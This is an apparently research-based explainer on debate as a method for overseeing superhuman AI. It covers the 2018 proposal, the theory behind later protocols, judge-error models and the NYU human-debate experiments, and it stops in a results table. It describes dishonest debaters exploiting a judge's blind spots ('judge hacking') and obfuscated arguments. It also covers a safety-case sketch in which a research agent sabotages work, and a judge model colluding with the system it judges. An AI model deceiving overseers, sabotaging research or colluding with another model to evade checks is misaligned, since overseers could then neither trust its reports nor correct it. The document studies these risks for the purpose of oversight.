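# What Human Debate Experiments Can Show About Overseeing Superhuman AI

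## What a debate experiment has to stand in for

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them, who therefore cannot check the systems' work unaided. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers to a question, a less capable judge reads the argument and picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 for systems far more capable than any they had. The experiments since then have used stand-ins, with people or present-day models in place of the future judge and debaters, and with questions whose answers the experimenters already knew.

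The need for methods like debate comes from how companies now train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

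### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, repeatedly playing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs do. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its answer.

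"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. All the considerations relevant to the choice form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single branch of it. If both players are strong and each steers towards the branch that suits them best, the outcome of the branch they follow is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move by a Go professional can still watch a game between two professionals and guess from the score who is better.

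All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that the game settles into an equilibrium (a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training can get close to this state with little loss of ability. Some idealised versions of the game have formal guarantees, including the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). But whether the central claim is true for a given kind of question and a given kind of judge is an empirical matter, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 proposal.

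In the one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate," two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, without using language or human participants. Both programs saw the image, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had no debaters that could think better than the judge, so they used debaters that knew more. Most later experiments have done the same, which makes it important to distinguish an information asymmetry from an expertise gap. An information asymmetry is a gap that experimenters create by letting the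 debaters read a source that the judge cannot see. An expertise gap is a gap in knowledge or reasoning skill that would remain even if the judge saw the source.

### Why the tests are indirect

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave the plainest reason experiments need a stand-in for superhuman AI: no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Models have improved enormously since. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code. But they still place work that experts can't understand in the future, and they expect AI to produce more than reviewers can check long before then. A system that beats its overseers at many tasks doesn't necessarily beat them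 at everything they might use to catch it out.

Even if such a system existed, a second obstacle would remain. Debate is for questions that have no other source of truth. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if another source existed, developers would train on it directly. Without one, nobody can tell whether a debate reached the right answer, so experimenters who want to report accuracy have to use questions that debate isn't meant for.

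Records of real-world use might help, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories do not publish everything about their training, so some may use these protocols without disclosing it, but outsiders could not learn from that use.

### People in place of machines

When Irving and Askell wrote, language models could not debate competently in plain English. Rather than wait for better models, they proposed using people as the debaters and keeping a human judge, which turns a question about machine learning into a social science experiment. Interface designers had long used a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the machine.

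Another reason for doing so, besides the weakness of the models of 2019, was that nobody knew how good people are as judges. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out should reach better verdicts with debate than without, but one who clings to the bias will reward whichever debater appeals to it, and a debater in training will learn to do that. They suspected that debate works only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, though they called this only an intuition and did not claim to know on which side people fall.

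The experimental question is whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* strategy is honest. Debaters chosen at random might make honesty look strong merely because none of them had practised lying.

Irving and Askell set many requirements for a suitable question. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible, or honesty wins too easily. The debaters must know more than the judge. A complete proof of the answer must be too long for the debate, since otherwise one side could just write it out. But the judge must still be able to check something, so the result of a coin toss that the judge never sees would not be a useful topic. The debaters' tone and timing should not reveal who is lying. The experiment needs enough questions and participants to produce statistically meaningful results. Ideally, the task would also probe known biases and resemble the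 scientific or ethical work that people will want from AI. Irving and Askell concede that these requirements conflict and that perhaps no single experiment can meet them all.

Their informal trials, which they present only as anecdotes, show how easily such a game can go wrong. In one, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by asking each side for as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for a machine. In another, two experts disputed a point in computational complexity theory, and the layperson judging them sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't correct the mistake because he or she never learned of it. In a later debate about quantum computers,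 letting the judge ask questions throughout solved that problem.

Language models can now debate, so the original reason for using human debaters has weakened. But *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still recommends human participants wherever models cannot yet carry out a protocol.

### Sandwiching and the comparison conditions

Researchers usually work around the missing answer key with a design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It places a model between two groups, non-experts and experts. The non-experts lack some knowledge or skill that the task requires, and they try to get reliable answers from the model through debate or another protocol, without help from the experts. The experts then grade the outcome. If the grade is poor, the researchers revise the protocol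 and try again. They hope to arrive at a protocol that works on the first attempt and makes the experts unnecessary.

Bowman and colleagues tried a reduced version, in which an answer key replaced the experts and the non-experts chatted with one assistant, without any debate. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%. On QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, they had five minutes per question and scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself. Published estimates for experts are 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY, so the help closed somewhat more than half of the gap between non-experts and experts on each task. However, the researchers left out two of their ten participants, who had done too well unaided to count as non-experts. Even when the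 remaining participants' pooled vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong 12% of the time on QuALITY and 19% on MMLU.

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the reasoning behind the design: if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, then experts using the same protocol might get reliable answers from a superhuman system. This assumes that the gap between experts and a superhuman system is the same kind of gap as the one between non-experts and experts. Most debate experiments test a smaller gap than that between a layperson and a real expert, because the "expert" has only read a short story that the "non-expert" has not.

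An accuracy figure needs a baseline. Michael and colleagues, whose debates at New York University used human debaters, introduced one they call consultancy. The judge questions a single expert, whom the experimenters assign to the wrong answer half the time. The expert gets twice the space per turn so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But an ordinary assistant does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Outperforming consultancy therefore shows that debate is better than an adviser who is as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one, which is a lower bar than being better than an ordinary assistant.

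The other comparison is the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no help. When the judge cannot see the story, this is close to guessing, and almost any quotation improves on it. When the judge has everything the debaters have, debate must improve on what the judge can work out alone. The choice of baseline can therefore change the conclusion. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random, but reliably beat direct answering only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

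### Four substitutions

External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and systems other than those tested. Suppose a schoolteacher, Nora, judges a dispute about whether the ship's cook betrayed the captain in a story she has not read. Two people who have read it argue opposite sides, quoting a few lines, and she picks the right side. Some years later, she judges two AI systems that disagree about whether a new proof is sound. The proof is hundreds of pages long, and no mathematician has been able to check it. Her success in judging the story is evidence about the proof only if the result still holds after four substitutions.

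Nora could settle the question about the story because the dispute came down to sentences she understood. A dispute about the proof might come down to something similar. Irving and colleagues imagine one debater naming the first faulty lemma and the other deriving it from an earlier theorem, and so on until they reach an inference so small that a reader who does not know the terms can see whether it follows. They leave open whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand. A result about stories carries over only if real disputes can also be reduced to steps the judge can check, in a debate short enough for her to follow. Some disputes may not be reducible in this way. Irving and colleagues mention conclusions that combine many pieces of evidence, and reasoning with concepts that nobody can formalise.

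The debaters in an experiment also have to stand in for more capable ones. Skill helps a dishonest debater as well as an honest one, so the honest side's advantage has to persist as both improve. Today's experiments can make debate look worse than it is, when an honest debater overlooks the decisive line in the story, or better than it is, when a dishonest debater lies clumsily. Debate also needs evenly matched opponents, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play matches their general ability by putting the same network on both sides, but it does not guarantee that finding a flaw in a proof is as easy as hiding one.

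Nora's ability as a judge may not carry over from fiction to mathematics, even though she seems to be the one part of the experiment that stays the same. Irving and Askell list this among the things that experiments must establish. Future overseers could well be better judges than Nora, because a laboratory can select and train its judges and have them work in teams. They may also be models rather than people. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and proposed that models trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates, in which case Nora stands in for a model that imitates her. Either way, the pattern of her mistakes must carry over to the future overseers. UK AISI lists limited attention, prior beliefs and moral blind spots as sources of systematic judge error, meaning mistakes that a judge makes predictably on some kind of question. Using many debates or a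 panel of judges averages out random mistakes but not shared ones, which a majority vote can make worse.

The last substitution concerns motive. Under the 2018 rules, both agents choose what to defend and may agree, so neither has to lie. Experimenters instead assign one debater to the correct answer and one to an incorrect answer, partly because people left to themselves might both tell the truth. Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest side beats *any* liar, honesty is the best strategy and training will find it. To test that, the assigned liar has to press as hard on the judge's weaknesses as a trained system would. A volunteer who argues for the cook's innocence because a researcher told him to may dislike lying or be bad at it, while a system trained on thousands of verdicts is rewarded for whatever moves the judge. Assignment also guarantees that one of the two answers is right,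 whereas two AI systems arguing about the proof could both be wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the choice between two wrong answers as underexplored.

Irving and Askell expected some kinds of result to carry over to advanced systems better than others. A finding that one debate format beats another may hold even if the accuracy measured for each format does not. A failure may also be more likely to carry over than a success, because they expect alignment to get harder as systems improve, unless the failure came from a clumsy honest debater. To cover the rest, they recommended many different experiments, each aimed at a different uncertainty, and admitted that this could miss interactions between the uncertainties. This is a serious worry. One experiment might find that a brilliant liar does little harm in a dispute about a story, where quotations limit what he can claim, and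 another that a half-hearted liar does little harm in a dispute about a proof. The two together would still not test a brilliant, determined liar arguing about a proof that Nora cannot read.

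## What the mathematics of debate assumes about the human judge

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover every possible liar, including liars far cleverer than any person or current model, and questions whose answers nobody knows. But the main results on debate rest on the very strong assumption that the human judge answers small questions correctly or makes only random errors.

### Reducing a large question to a small one

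Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in "yes", and Bob says it doesn't. Nora, the judge, can check one step but doesn't have time to check a million. Alice writes down the state of the calculation halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of the two halves must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after twenty rounds a single step remains for Nora to check. If Alice lied about the result, Bob can keep choosing the half with a mistake until the faulty step is the only one left. But if she told the truth, every step is correct, so the last one will pass Nora's check whichever halves Bob picks.

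An argument in ordinary language can shrink in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine that one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function line by line, and the reviewer objects to the line that calls a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The dispute is now about a version number, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

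In a variant called cross-examination, Alice writes out all the steps at once, Bob points to one of them, and Nora reads only that step. The debaters can also question copies of each other that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for a liar to keep a story consistent.

The 2018 proposal contains a proof that recursive debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes a very long time. Cross-examination extends this result to a larger class. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not show whether an honest debater with limited computing power would win.

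### A flawless judge with limited patience

Most experiments have used little or no recursion, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In the usual experiment, two debaters present evidence until time runs out. Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed a simple model of this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In the model, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters choose their answers and then take turns revealing one fact each, up to N per side. The judge starts with the correct odds, updates them perfectly and could catch any debater who misreported a fact. Her only limitation is that she stops listening after 2N facts.

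If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, truth-telling wins, because the honest debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. With N + 1 relevant facts, this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey construct questions for which optimal play can produce the largest possible error, and others for which the expected error is one half on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some questions are difficult for debate because the true answer takes more evidence to support than the false one. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether all thirty clauses of a contract are sound, each clause has an independent 50% chance of being sound, and each side may present twenty facts. If all thirty are sound, the honest debater can show this for only twenty, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge should then put the chance that the other ten are all sound at 1 in 1,024, so she sides with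 the liar even though her reasoning is correct. Other questions depend on whether the number of facts of some kind is odd or even, so she can't decide until she has heard the last one. A liar can also stall by raising a problem that takes one turn to state and several to rebut.

Debate works better in the model when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Both sides then present their strongest arguments first, and the judge's error is only the difference between the evidence each side has left. She can stop early once the losing side has nothing left that is strong enough to change the result.

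Kovařík and Carey also show that, in their model, a debate that gives a large advantage to whoever speaks last is probably far from tracking the truth. Experimenters can check for this advantage by swapping the speaking order and seeing whether the verdict changes, even on a question whose answer nobody knows. An unchanged verdict doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, because a judge with a fixed bias might give the same wrong verdict in either order.

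A recursive debate would handle the contract easily, because its rules would force the sceptic to name an unsound clause. Recursion therefore makes up for much of a judge's lack of time. Experiments with simple protocols lack recursion, so they do not test the theorems about recursive debate, and a disappointing result does not refute those theorems.

### What the later protocols guarantee

Computer scientists have long known how a weak machine can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. But the classic results require an exact definition of the task, and they fail when the calculation includes calls to a black box, such as a person's judgement. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got around this problem by making two powerful machines compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented protocols for such calculations that use only one, so competition may not always be necessary.

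The 2023 protocols are "doubly efficient", meaning that both the debaters and the judge can do their part with reasonable effort. Suppose some steps of a calculation require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with little more work than the calculation itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. With cross-examination, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the calculation is. The theorem applies only if a person with enough patience could have checked the whole written argument. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too strong an assumption.

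People don't always give the same answer twice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider judgements that vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. It predicts that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in one study, and its opponent disputes this. The organisers then poll raters about that study. The system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

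This version requires that the final result not be too sensitive to small changes in the judgements. If changing the probability of every judgement by up to one percentage point can change the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of judgements required grows with K². That number does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best achievable, so this figure is not an estimate of how many samples would be needed in practice.

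The doubly-efficient protocols also require Alice to write out the whole argument. Recursive debate spares her that, but it lets her use an obfuscated argument, a problem first seen in experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Bob can use a fast test to show that a huge number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false but not which one, so he has to guess and will almost certainly be wrong.

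In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim again. She earns more the further off Bob is, provided she got the direction right. In the final round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which he is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, he will be off by at most 0.01. An obfuscated argument therefore earns her very little.

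An honest Alice can count on winning only if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times as large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among studies has ρ = 4 if two thirds of the studies favour a drug. A chain of ten subclaims that must all be true has ρ = 10. Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks as ρ grows and as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, it is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can have a payoff of up to 1, so the training signal would be very faint. Bob's workload also rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to stay small.

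When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. They corrected the main theorem in July 2026 because an earlier version's definition of stability made the proof fail.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They model the disputed calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that location and three values, the gate's output and its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, she reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the amount she reads grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around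 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is roughly the minimum for that size if every bit matters. By their formula, a circuit of a trillion gates could require her to read only 43 bits.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. The paper lists the effect of human value judgements among its open problems. Because the judge checks only one gate, even after a debate about a trillion operations, the outcome depends on whether she reads that gate correctly.

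### The judge as an oracle

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents human judgement as an oracle H, which takes a question from a set X and returns an answer from a set Y. Because the same person may answer differently on different days, H assigns each question a probability distribution over the possible answers, written H: X → ΔY. A verifier M is a procedure that would work through the entire tree of arguments and ask H the small questions at the ends of its branches. Running M in full would take too much work, and debate is a way to get the same result with less. The paper's assumption about the judge is that M(H), meaning M with its questions answered by H, is safe, since otherwise the result would not be worth having.

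The theorems show that a debate can reproduce what M(H) would have concluded, but they treat H's answers as correct by definition. In the caffeine example, the system wins by predicting what the raters will say, whether or not the study has a flaw. If nearly all raters overlook the same flaw, the honest move under the rules is to report that they will find nothing wrong. The review then includes a bad study, even though the proof is still valid.

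Irving distinguishes noise from systematic error. Suppose Nora answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, and her mistakes are random. If M asks her eleven times, independently, and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result falls from 10% to about 0.03%. But if the wording misleads her into answering wrongly nine times out of ten, the majority will be wrong 99.97% of the time. To avoid a systematic error, M would have to ask different questions, which Irving calls a lot to ask of M.

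A judge who rarely makes mistakes can still give many wrong verdicts if a dishonest debater chooses which question she sees. Suppose Nora is right about 99% of small questions and always wrong about the other 1%, with the errors scattered independently. A large question that breaks down into 100 small ones contains at least one that she gets wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the small question she judged were picked at random, she would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest Bob can lead the debate to a sound step that Nora will reject, and a dishonest Alice can place her false step where Nora will accept it. If the liar can always find such a step and steer the debate to it, Nora gives the wrong verdict in about 63% of debates. Her average-case accuracy on small questions is 99%, but her worst-case accuracy, on the questions an adversary would choose, is 0%. To bring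 the 63% below 5%, her error rate on small questions would have to be about 0.05%, and lower still for longer arguments.

Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. In this example it could succeed at most about 63% of the time, and the rate may be lower because the liar may not know where Nora's mistakes are. A newcomer is less likely to know than a system trained on thousands of her verdicts. Real errors also tend to cluster. If Nora goes wrong only on conditional probabilities, most debates about contracts may contain no exploitable questions, while a debate about medical screening could contain dozens.

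A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. Suppose three judges each get 1% of questions wrong, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is then wrong on about 0.03% of questions, and the chance of at least one wrong decision in a set of 100 falls from 63% with a single judge to about 3%. If all three judges have the same blind spots, it stays at 63%. How much a jury would help in practice therefore depends on how much people's errors overlap, which only experiments can measure.

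### How much error a protocol can tolerate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results would hold if the oracle were wrong about some questions. Irving's partial remedy allows the judge H to be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. This fraction weights each question by how often it comes up under some distribution μ.

Under the new rule, Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark a set of questions in advance, making up at most a fraction ε of μ. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob's answer replaces Nora's. If Alice is lying and relies on Nora's mistakes, Bob can mark exactly the questions where Nora makes them. When the debaters have unlimited power, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of questions.

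Bob may also be the liar, in which case he will use the rule against a true argument. If ε is 1% and the debate can lead to 100 equally likely questions, he controls one of them. That is enough to defeat a proof that needs all 100 steps, but it barely weakens a conclusion supported by 67 of 100 independent findings. True arguments therefore need some redundancy, as in prover-estimator debate, and many mathematical proofs would lack it in their usual form.

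The choice of μ matters a lot. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily answer, with the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. A person who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong about nearly all the strange ones that debaters learn to ask, because those might all fall in the remaining 1%. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but they would still have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions.

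Bob's set of marked questions may also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject a given question. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and it is unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide on ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Sometimes a larger, more expert team with more time can give better answers, and comparing the two sets of answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known, though that is hard to arrange. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work,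 then lower it slightly. He admitted that "this option isn't amazing". It shows how much error developers can guard against while keeping the system useful, which may be less than the error people actually make. The comparison with expert teams is better evidence, but it misses any mistake that the experts share.

Wei Dai also doubted that many true arguments would survive. If μ covers every subject, all the questions relevant to a single dispute may make up less than ε of it, and Bob could then mark every one of them. Irving's reply did not address this point. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude a description of people. They make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a direction the manipulator chooses.

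### What a safety case would need from experiments

Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts: training has made the agent good at debate, an agent that plays the debate game well gives mostly correct answers, further training keeps the agent honest while it is in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

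The claim that good play produces correct answers depends on the judge. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the judge is a model trained to imitate people, so they need one limit on how far human judgement departs systematically from reality and another on how far the model departs systematically from human judgement. They propose to support the limit on human error with trial debates. In subjects such as mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, although the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, researchers can see whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, but they could miss unknown biases. Nobody yet knows how low the error has to be. The limit on the model's error raises a different worry, that the model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion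 with the system it judges.

Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case. They hope it will help to have better tools, choose judges carefully, and let debaters block questions that people answer unreliably. Even flawless answers to small questions would not be enough, though, because a debater could change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only one subclaim at a time would approve both.

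The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does not require the agent to be right every time. Because nobody can tell where the judging will fail, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and then argue that sabotage would take many errors. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and at most 1% are bad, it can take at most 10 bad actions, so it could carry out a plot that needs five but not one that needs 50. An average error rate is therefore useful evidence where harm has to accumulate, but it offers little reassurance where one bad action can cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their argument would hold in that case.

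Mathematics alone can show that if the judge's answers are right, an honest debater can beat every liar with a feasible amount of work. It can also show which arguments would survive a given amount of judge error. It cannot establish how often people are wrong about the questions that skilled debaters bring to them, how much different judges' errors overlap, how well a debater can predict those errors, or how many important arguments are redundant enough to survive them. Testing a judge on a random sample of questions measures none of these quantities. To find her worst-case accuracy, someone has to search as persistently as a trained debater would for questions she gets wrong.

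## Human debaters and human judges with a hidden story

In three experiments published in 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University had people argue about short stories in front of judges who had not read them. Theorems about debate assume that the judge's answers are correct, whereas these experiments measured how often judges were wrong when someone was trying to mislead them. In the first two, the arguments made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. In the third, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates.

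### How researchers chose the questions

All three experiments took their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset built by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most of whom had studied or worked in literature or teaching, to read texts of up to 6,000 words and write ten multiple-choice questions about each. Three to five people then answered each question after reading the whole text with no time limit. Another five could see the text for only 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword. Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers got it right, and they paid writers a bonus for such questions. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard. When new readers answered a sample without time pressure, their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

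Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Fiction suits an experiment on debate because a judge who has never read a story can't know why a spy in it sold ammunition to two Cubans, whereas she might answer a question about real espionage from what she remembers from school. The third experiment used only these stories, and in 91% of its debates, judges gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55% before the debaters had written anything.

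Even when the story is fictional, judges can still draw on their assumptions about how spies and governments behave, and the wording of the answers can hint at which one is right. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested without the text chose the right answer out of four 43% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Readers thought that 81% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of context, and 26% at least a third of the text. When Pang and colleagues gave models about 300 words from each text, picked by software for their similarity to the correct answer, the best model scored 78%, about 15 points below people. They concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full text. But *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, reports that extracting a few paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. *L-Eval*'s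 assessment probably fits debate better, because a debater who has read the story can choose better passages than the software of 2021 and explain how they fit together.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for assigned answers, about half of them wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers had a reason to deceive because they earned 50 cents whenever a judge picked a wrong answer they had defended, and only 10 cents for a right one.

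The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the story available. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and patient readers. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Giving some early judges 120 seconds instead of 60 hardly changed the results, so lack of time to read the arguments is not a good explanation for why adding them didn't raise accuracy.

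The workers also made a small systematic error by favoring longer arguments. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than the others. A debater could exploit this by padding. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as too misleading. These workers were no more or less accurate than the rest.

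Parrish and colleagues suspected the arguments failed because the writers had composed them separately, so neither argument exposed the other's flaws. They tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain.

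After reading the arguments and rebuttals, these judges were right on 72.2% of questions, wrong on 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and excerpts, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Abstentions roughly tripled, and judges were right on 83% of the questions they still answered, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

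Poor writing does not seem to be the reason, since both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10 when Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals. They noticed that the liar had a strong disadvantage when one answer was plainly true and the other plainly false. But the two sides were about equally convincing when both answers were defensible and one was merely better, as with questions about the mood of a story. Pang and colleagues classed 28% of a sample of QuALITY questions as requiring interpretation or a reading of symbols, so a wrong verdict on this dataset does not always mean that a judge chose a false answer over a true one.

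### A debate that lasts until the judge is satisfied

The third experiment, by Michael and colleagues, gave the judge no access to the story. Its 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They debated hard questions that every patient reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

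Each debater first writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then take turns. Each turn allows 750 characters, up to 250 of which can be quoted from the story, so two debaters can reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round. The software highlights quotations so the judge knows they are verbatim. After each round, the judge can ask questions, states how likely she thinks each answer is, and decides whether to continue. She sees new speeches only when both are ready, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write.

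The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is her final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. If she says 50% and stops at once, she scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, she scores about −0.15 if she says 90% and is right, −3.3 if she says 90% and is wrong, and −6.6 if she says 99% and is wrong. She does best under this rule by reporting what she believes. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability she gives to his answer. Participants competed for places on leaderboards, with a separate one for dishonest debaters, while judges' pay depended only on their hours.

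Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. People argued in some sessions, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, argued in others. All the judges were people.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters of new quotation per round | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 11 points |
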